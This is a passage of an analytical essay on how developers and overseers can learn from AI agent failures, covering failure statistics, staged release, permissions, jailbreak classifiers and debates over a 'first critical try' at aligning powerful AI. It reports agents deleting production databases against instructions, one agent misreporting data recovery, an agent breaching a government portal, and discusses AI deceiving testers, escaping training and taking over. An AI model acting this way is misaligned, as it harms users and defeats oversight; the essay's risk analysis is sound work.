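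Better models will presumably make fewer of these errors. GPT-6 Astra took no destructive actions in OpenAI's tests, but overseers need to know how much they can conclude from that.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails with probability $p$ in each session, independently of the other sessions. The chance of no failures in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, we can set this chance to 5%:

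$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After $n$ sessions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

Therefore, even after ten jobs without a failure, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%, so the developer with the junctions could not have ruled out a failure rate of one in four. A company with much more data can rule out much lower rates, but it also runs many more sessions. If a type of failure never appeared in 54,000 simulated tasks, about as many as OpenAI used for Astra, its rate could still be 1 in 18,000. In a service with a million sessions a day, that would be 56 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that there will be no more than one failure a day on average, the company would need three million sessions without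 such a failure.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A developer who had tested an agent only on ordinary folders could have run three million sessions without learning anything about junctions.

### How many kinds of failure are still unseen?

The rule of three applies to failures an overseer has thought to look for. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate how often failures of a type not yet seen will occur. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Turing.

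Suppose an overseer has 200 incident reports and has sorted them by type. Thirty of the types have only one report each, and all the others have several. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is

$$\frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{30}{200} = 15\%,$$

where $N$ is the number of reports and $N_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once.

This works because the next incident is in nearly the same position as a report taken at random from the pile. Of the 200 reports, 30 are the only ones of their type, so a report taken at random has a 15% chance of being of a type missing from the other 199. About three of the next 20 incidents should therefore be of types that the overseer has never seen.

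The result depends on how finely the overseer sorts the reports. If the four deletions above all count as "agent deletes data it should have kept", no type has been seen just once, and the estimate is zero. If the overseer sorts them by cause, each may be its own type, which would make the estimate 100%. Four cases are far too few for an estimate, but the same problem arises with 200. It is probably most useful to group cases that share a fix. A longer recovery window would have helped in several of these cases, but a check for junctions would have helped in only one.

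The estimate also assumes that future incidents come from the same mixture as past ones, but a new model or tool can change the mixture suddenly. Press reports are a poor sample too, because the press is more likely to cover a database deleted in nine seconds than a spreadsheet with a wrong total. And the estimate covers only how often new types of incident occur, not how severe they are, so a 15% chance of a new type could mean a minor nuisance or a disaster.

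### One model, a million sessions

A person who makes a mistake makes it once before having a chance to learn from it. Copies of the same model can make it in many places before anyone fixes it. If a service runs $s$ sessions a day, and a hazard causes harm in a share $p$ of them, the expected number of harmful events is

$$E = s\,p\,(d+f),$$

where $d$ is the number of days until the developer notices the problem and $f$ is the number of days it then takes to fix it.

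A hazard that does harm once in 100,000 sessions causes ten harmful events a day if there are a million sessions a day. If the developer notices the first one at once and needs three days for a fix, about 30 more people are harmed in the meantime. The developer may learn enough from one mistake, but users are still at risk until the fix reaches every copy.

Testing before release is likely to miss rare hazards. Suppose ten hazards each occur once in 100,000 sessions and another thousand each occur once in a billion. If the developer runs 100,000 realistic tests before release, those tests should reveal about six of the ten more common hazards but have only about a 10% chance of revealing any of the thousand rarer ones.

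After release, the remaining four common hazards will almost certainly all appear on the first day, and will cause well over 100 harmful events before the three-day fixes arrive. Over the first year, the service will also meet about 306 of the thousand rare hazards:

$$1000\times\left(1-e^{-0.365}\right)\approx 306.$$

The exponent is the 365 million sessions in a year divided by a billion. The result is nearly one first error a day, from hazards that each seemed negligible. Hardly any of these errors will repeat within three days, so fixing them faster would prevent almost no repeats. For rare hazards, an overseer has to limit how much damage a single error can do, but that doesn't help if even one error is too many.

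These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many rare hazards real agents face. But the example still shows why a million sessions a day can keep producing first errors, even if testing has found most of the common hazards.

The calculation treats sessions as independent, but a change to a shared service can cause thousands of copies of an agent to fail at once. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update to ordinary security software from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers before the company withdrew it 78 minutes later.

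### The days before anyone notices

PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes because it used the database every day. Damage to somebody else's system can take much longer to discover. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data on Medicare, the public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (*Information Age*, November 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

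The gap was at least two months. In the example with ten harmful events a day, two months without a fix would mean about 600 events instead of 30. A developer can fix its own agents before it tells anyone else, so a late report does not always mean a late fix. But until someone reports the breach, the owner of the breached system can't look for damage, and other developers can't check whether their own agents do the same thing.

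Some US states now set deadlines for reporting the most serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). If other developers' agents had the same hazard, again at ten harmful events a day, they would cause about 150 in 15 days and 30 in 72 hours.

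The shorter deadline would save less than this. The deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so shortening it doesn't speed up discovery. The reports go to state officials, who would then have to warn other developers. And California's law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent that deleted a company's database would normally not trigger a report.

An agent can shorten the delay by reporting its own errors, as Claude did in the September and November cases. These reports are useful but not reliable. Replit's agent, for example, gave Lemkin wrong information about whether he could recover his data.

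### What lowers the number

A developer can release a new agent to a small share of users first. If 1% of the million daily sessions use the new version, a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 sessions will appear about once every ten days. If the developer then takes three days to fix it, they can expect 0.3 further events in that time, instead of the 30 they would expect if every session used the new version. CrowdStrike began to release updates of this kind in stages after its accident.

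Staged release takes time, however. By the rule of three, the developer needs 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of meeting this hazard, which would take 30 days at 1% of traffic. In that time, the developer would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of meeting any given one-in-a-billion hazard. Staged release therefore works well against common hazards that tests have missed but does little against rare ones.

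Written instructions reduce errors, as OpenAI's tests of a confirmation policy showed, but don't prevent all of them. The agents in the Replit, PocketOS and junction cases all had instructions that should have stopped them. Crane lists earlier examples with Cursor, including one in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent then ran more commands. We can't calculate a failure rate from such cases, because people don't report the times an agent obeyed.

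Limited permissions work even if the agent disobeys. If the token that Crane created for web addresses had worked only for web addresses, the agent could not have used it to delete the database. Crane and Railway disagree about whether such a limited token was possible. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the website made it too easy to create the broadest kind. The narrower tokens he describes mostly restrict a program to certain places, such as one project, whereas Crane wanted to restrict which actions it could take. A token restricted to the test environment would have helped only if the test and live systems had separate volumes, which the agent never checked.

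Permissions also have to cover people. The Railway customer who lost data on April 13 had permission to delete the volume but selected it by mistake, so only a way to undo the deletion would have helped.

On May 1, 2026, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* that deletions sent by programs would also wait 48 hours before becoming permanent. If an agent causes 30 deletions and users notice nine out of ten of them within 48 hours, three become permanent instead of 30. This window would have been ample for PocketOS or Baude, but it would not protect an archive that somebody opens once a year.

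Two customer reports offer a little evidence on how such safeguards perform with agents. Later in May, danniel-porto (2026) complained in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's built-in agent had erased a database while looking into a crash. Railway replied automatically that the agent had only proposed the deletion, and that the system had discarded the proposal. Another customer, johanstivenrengifo, reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the same agent had deleted a database and left an empty one in its place. Neither report shows how often the safeguard works.

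Backups need to be where the agent can't delete them. Overseers can test this by asking what would survive if the agent ran the most destructive command its permissions allow. For the developer with the junctions, only a list of file names survived.

### Sharing what went wrong

Companies can learn from another company's first error if a shared record includes the details they need. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, has an AI-generated summary that reports a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss", but mentions neither the overly powerful token nor the later recovery. Readers learn that agents can delete databases, which was already well known, but not what to change.

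The reply to antjanlaban was much more useful, since it identified the exact command and the safeguard that the command bypassed. But it was in a support forum, where PocketOS had no particular reason to look. Railway was in the best position to act on it, because a single change to the command would protect every customer. Nobody seems to have measured how many repeat errors public incident databases prevent.

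### Fixes from a single example

Developers can also try to make each fix prevent similar failures. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Rapid Response* on *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to provide help its developer wants it to refuse. They assumed that some jailbreaks will always get through, and asked how well a developer can block other jailbreaks of the same kind after seeing one or a few examples.

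Their method has a language model write many variations on each jailbreak the developer has observed, a step they call *proliferation*. The developer then trains a classifier on these variations to recognize similar prompts before they reach the main model. Given one example of each jailbreaking strategy, the best version cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of variants less similar to the examples by a factor of more than 15.

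If a fix for accidents worked equally well, a hazard that had caused ten harmful events a day would cause about one a month in familiar forms, or about 20 a month if all the later events were less similar variants. The difference matters because a fleet of agents will keep meeting new variants.

Anthropic adopted a similar approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against misuse for weapons. It said it could often respond to a newly discovered jailbreak by generating similar ones and training a new classifier on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a way to train classifiers without first finding a jailbreak. A language model generates the training data from written rules about what is allowed and forbidden. In automated tests, the resulting classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86%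 to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. But people write the rules, so the rules can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of.

Accidents may be harder to block than jailbreaks. A jailbreak often looks suspicious as text, but a command that empties a test folder looks the same whether the folder holds copies or junctions to live files. A classifier that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart, however many variations it has trained on. A safeguard also has to check where each folder leads.

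## Are there mistakes of which not even one can be allowed?

After each of the four deletions, people could still look for backups and change the agent's permissions. Some mistakes would leave nobody to do this. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a risk *terminal* if it would kill those it affects or cripple them for good. He called lesser risks, such as having a car stolen, *endurable*. An *existential risk* is terminal for humanity, because it would end intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential.

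People learned to deal with epidemics, poisonous foods and car accidents by trial and error, because these have happened many times. Bostrom argued that this can't work for existential risks, since there is no opportunity to learn from errors. People have to foresee such dangers and pay for prevention in advance. A group of robots could lose two of its members and still learn from the loss, because a third could use what they had found out, but human extinction would leave nobody to use the lesson.

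### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to AI in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin*, which first appeared in 2022. The institute (MIRI) studies *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI to pursue goals that people can live with. The argument has three premises.

1. Failure is final. A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so nobody could correct the error and try again.
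2. Earlier trials teach too little. People can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill them, and what works on weak AI may fail on strong AI.
3. Somebody will make the attempt. Developers who hold back only delay it.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why developers can't learn enough from earlier trials. They can't let a dangerous AI act, see whether it kills its operators, and penalize it if it does. They have to train it in safe conditions and hope that the training carries over. Some problems may also appear only in capable systems. For example, an AI can't deliberately deceive its developers about its goals until it is clever enough. Yudkowsky guesses that if deception appears about as early as the average alignment problem, around half of all alignment problems will first appear after it. By then, good behavior would no longer be reliable evidence of good goals.

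Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading AI developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that holding back and building only weak, safe systems doesn't help, because someone else will build a stronger one. In his view, only stopping all progress in computer hardware and software worldwide would remove this time limit.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After* divides history at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone. Developers have to align an AI before that point, and the alignment has to hold afterward, in conditions where they could never thoroughly test it.

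These premises imply that the first critical try has to succeed, but not that it will probably fail. Joe Carlsmith (2024) makes this point in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. Anyone who sips from a bottle of water makes a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison and they couldn't learn from that mistake. This isn't worrying, because poison is so unlikely. The argument therefore needs a fourth premise, that failure is reasonably likely. Yudkowsky believes failure is close to certain with current methods, but whether he is right depends on how hard alignment is, which the lack of a second try doesn't settle.

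Even a small risk matters if it is repeated often, as with the robot that keeps wiping square ten. Carlsmith notes that developers who get the first critical try right may then build something more powerful.

### Do small failures teach enough about large ones?

Most critics accept that some failures would be final, but they disagree about how much people can learn beforehand. Carlsmith points to the moon landing as a complex task that people got right on the first try, after practicing in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones.

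Yudkowsky (2026) replies in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that experiments do teach something, but perhaps not enough. One of his examples is the space probe Mars Observer. NASA had experience with earlier probes, vacuum chambers for testing, and an excellent knowledge of the physics, but it lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidizer leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during the 11-month flight, which no test on Earth had reproduced, and then exploded when the engine restarted.

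Another example is the lander Viking 1, which shows that an error can't be undone if it destroys the means of undoing it. The lander could receive new software by radio, and in 1982, after six years on Mars, it received an update intended to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could never receive a correction.

These cases show that experience and good engineering don't guarantee success, but we can't infer from them how often a single try fails. Viking 1 was also NASA's first attempt to land on Mars, and it worked. Yudkowsky's third example is France, which had no second chance to improve its border defenses after Germany invaded in 1940. A comment on *Irretrievability* points out that the German attack was also a single try, and that it succeeded.

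Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025) that AI developers learn less from a failure than rocket engineers do. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, NASA identified damaged wiring, a leaky coolant line and a cabin full of pure oxygen as probable causes. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers, by contrast, usually retrain a misbehaving AI until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so there may be no moderate disaster to learn from.

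The replies from 2025 and 2026 attack different parts of the argument.

- A review in Lawfare (2025) says that Yudkowsky and Soares leave three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. These correspond to the likelihood of failure, its finality, and what people can learn beforehand.
- A comment on *The Problem*, another statement of MIRI's position, considers a period of three years in which developers could work on nearly human-level AI. The commenter estimates that this would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. This concedes that the danger is real but disputes how little earlier trials teach.
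- Several comments on *Irretrievability* make the same objection more generally. They accept that there is a critical try, and say that the disagreement is about how much knowledge transfers to it, which historical analogies can't settle.
- Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their reply to the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. That charge would be fair if no result from weaker AI could ever count against the prediction.

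A comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* defends Yudkowsky's side against the claim that progress is gradual. It says that even if the path from survivable failures to fatal ones is continuous, people still need to generalize from one to the other. This is right, but gradual progress can still make each step smaller and leave more time to study it. If AI develops very fast, that time may not exist. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects that, by default, there won't be time for slow trial and error.

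Researchers could measure part of this by checking whether a fix developed on one generation of models still works on the next. A long series of successes would make Yudkowsky's second premise less plausible. But each test would involve an AI that couldn't take over if it tried, so these tests couldn't show what an AI would do once it was able to take over.

### Can people avoid the decisive try?

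Carlsmith also questions whether anyone has to build an AI that could kill everyone. He calls a try critical if AI has a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried, and he distinguishes four forms of this advantage.

| Advantage | Which AIs could take over | Can people prevent the situation? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI acting alone | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with any one AI |
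| Coordination | Several AIs working together | Harder, because people may need some AIs to defend against others |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seeking power at about the same time, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them isn't enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to stop each one |

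Carlsmith thinks it is plausible that no single AI will ever be able to take over, and that people should work to keep it that way. But this may require many powerful AIs to keep each other in check, and they might cooperate against people, so preventing one critical try could lead to another.

Yudkowsky replies that if such a plan fails, everyone dies, so the plan itself can be tried only once. The same would be true of a worldwide ban that somebody secretly broke, so the choice between plans should depend on which is least likely to fail.

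### What it costs to forbid every error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky spent much of his career arguing against the demand that new technology be safe from the start. Shortly after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he wrote in a letter, *Trial Without Error*, that people who can't do anything without knowing how it will turn out "can't do anything new at all". The steam engine would never have passed such a test. Avoiding a risk can also cause harm, as when expensive energy damages poor people's health.

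In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky compared *anticipation*, which means preventing harm, with *resilience*, which means learning from harm and recovering from it. He usually preferred resilience, partly because he thought a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks, which he called the rule of sacrifice. For instance, some companies have to fail for an economy to adapt.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation requires people to know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and what would prevent it without making matters worse. They may know none of this about a new hazard. A society that tried to guard against every conceivable danger would also use up the money and skills it needs to deal with the dangers it missed.

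Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, accepts that people have to take some risks to become safer, but objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms without asking who gets which. People who may suffer from someone else's errors are unlikely to be reassured by vague future benefits. Short adds that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, often through the kind of government monitoring that Wildavsky distrusted.

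The rule of sacrifice assumes that the whole survives when a part fails, and that assumption doesn't hold for an existential risk. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) recognized this kind of exception in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, writing that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they couldn't recover from.

Wildavsky and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about when to believe that a terminal risk exists, and less about how to treat one. Bostrom counts a risk as existential if people at the time can't rule it out, even if it later turns out to have been impossible, as with the fear that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. By this standard, it is easy to imagine a terminal risk in almost any powerful technology, so the rule must also consider how probable the risk is, or it would forbid the sip of water as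 well as the steam engine.

### When is it enough to correct errors afterward?

In *Low-stakes alignment*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano explains when an AI can learn from difficult cases as they arise, so that its developer doesn't have to foresee them all. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if no handful of decisions matters much, only the AI's average behavior over a long time. If the AI starts making bad decisions in such a situation, its developer can collect new examples and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

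Christiano's formal goal is for the AI's total result to fall short of an aligned AI's by at most about

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of decisions, $\rho$ is the most damage that a single decision can do, and $k$ is the number of decisions the AI makes before retraining takes effect.

Suppose each decision can earn or lose at most 1 point, and retraining takes effect after 100 decisions. Ignoring constants, the limit for a million decisions is 1 × 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 points, or 10% of the points available. For 100 million decisions, the limit falls to 1% of the points available. But if one decision can lose a million points, the limit for a million decisions is 100 billion points, which is far more than there is to lose, so it guarantees nothing. A situation is *high-stakes* when $\rho k$, the damage the AI can do before anyone corrects it, is large compared with everything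 at stake.

The same model can be low-stakes or high-stakes, depending on its permissions. An agent that sorts customer emails is low-stakes if someone can retrieve the ones it misplaces, but not if it also has a token like the one used to delete the PocketOS database. Limiting permissions and keeping separate backups both reduce $\rho$.

Christiano assumes that the developer can accurately judge how good each decision was. The mathematical guarantee covers only simple learning problems, though he expects something similar for neural networks. Disaster is still possible when stakes are low. If people can't understand what an AI is doing, thousands of small changes may gradually make the situation worse, none of which looks serious enough to stop.

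### Looking for the fatal error in advance

For high-stakes decisions, Christiano (2016) proposed a different approach in *Learning with catastrophes*. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He proposed making the AI commit such errors in invented situations, where they do no harm.

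1. An *adversary*, a second AI, invents a situation, and the first AI responds.
2. A judge decides whether the response was catastrophic.
3. If it was, the AI trains on the example with a score of −1, and the search begins again.
4. Only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row does the AI act in the real world. The search is repeated before every real task.

If this process could search every possible situation, it would provably find and remove all of a competent learner's catastrophic errors. But the number of situations grows exponentially, so a real search can cover only a tiny share of them. A learner that passes every test may therefore still fail in rare cases, and the real world may also contain situations that the adversary would never generate.

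The judge also has to recognize a catastrophe. A powerful AI might do something that looks harmless to people but isn't, so Christiano suggests using a team of people and AI as the judge, which together would be more competent than the AI being tested. He acknowledges serious problems with the approach and doesn't think it can work on its own.

The tests also have to be harmless. *Online Learning 2* points out that if an AI can escape from its training simulation, failures during training are no longer acceptable. This makes Yudkowsky's second premise relevant again, because the AIs most worth testing are also the most dangerous to test.

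### One volunteer first

A smaller version of this problem arises in medicine whenever researchers first test a new drug on people, because they can't learn everything from animals. On March 13, 2006, a clinic at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. The doses were about ten minutes apart. The first man complained of a headache about five minutes after the last had received his dose. All six soon suffered organ failure. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

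The dose had seemed cautious because, at 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, it was a five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. But later research found that some of the monkeys' immune cells lacked the receptor through which the drug had set off the reaction in people, so tests on monkeys couldn't reveal the hazard.

A calculation from the drug's chemistry gives a different picture. The share of receptors that a drug occupies is roughly

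$$\frac{C}{C+K},$$

where $C$ is its concentration in the blood and $K$ is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. At the dose the men received, $C$ was about ten times $K$, so the drug occupied about 91% of the receptors. A hundredth of that dose would have occupied about 9%. Since 2007, European guidance has advised researchers to consider the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, as well as the highest dose that was safe in animals.

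The guidance also favors giving the drug to one person first, often called a *sentinel*, and waiting before anyone else receives it. If a drug harms everyone who takes it, a sentinel reduces the number of injured volunteers from six to one. The benefit is much smaller for rare reactions, as it is with the staged release of software. If a drug harms each volunteer with probability $p$, the expected number of injuries is $6p$ when all six receive it together and $p + (1-p)\,5p$ with a sentinel. For $p = 10\%$, these are 0.6 and 0.55.

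Researchers also decide in advance when to stop. Under the European guidance revised in 2017, a trial should stop giving the drug after one serious reaction that it may have caused, or after two people in the same group have severe but less serious reactions. The rule therefore allows one serious injury, but it protects the others only if researchers learn of that injury before giving the next doses. In Rennes in 2016, a volunteer in another drug trial went to hospital on the fifth day of dosing, and staff gave the drug to the other five in his group the next morning. The man died, and four of the others also fell ill. A sentinel would have helped only if the researchers had waited more than five days before giving the drug to the rest of the group.

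### How far the comparison goes

Some of this carries over to AI. A developer can begin with few permissions, run one copy before the others, and decide beforehand which failure will end the trial. One copy may even be a better sentinel than one volunteer, because copies of a model are identical, unlike people's bodies, though the copies will face different situations.

Unlike a drug, a sufficiently capable AI might recognize that it is being tested with little power and behave well until it is given more. Yudkowsky compares such a test to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. Developers also have no equivalent of the formula for receptors that would let them calculate how much more dangerous the next step will be.

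The drug reaction also stayed within the volunteers' bodies, and the clinic could end the trial by giving no more doses. An AI that copied itself to other computers could keep running after its developer stopped the trial. As with Viking 1, the error would have removed the means of correcting it, so a stopping rule would fail.

The largest difference is consent. Volunteers in a drug trial read about the risks and can refuse or leave, and an ethics committee reviews the plan. The men in London had agreed to take part, though they couldn't have known about a hazard that the researchers had missed. Yudkowsky and Soares object to research that makes viruses more dangerous, because it endangers bystanders "who did not sign up to have their lives risked". The same objection applies to any trial of an AI that could kill people outside the laboratory. A drug company can ask six people for their consent,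 but there is no procedure for asking everyone. The nearest substitute is probably a decision by governments that answer to the public.
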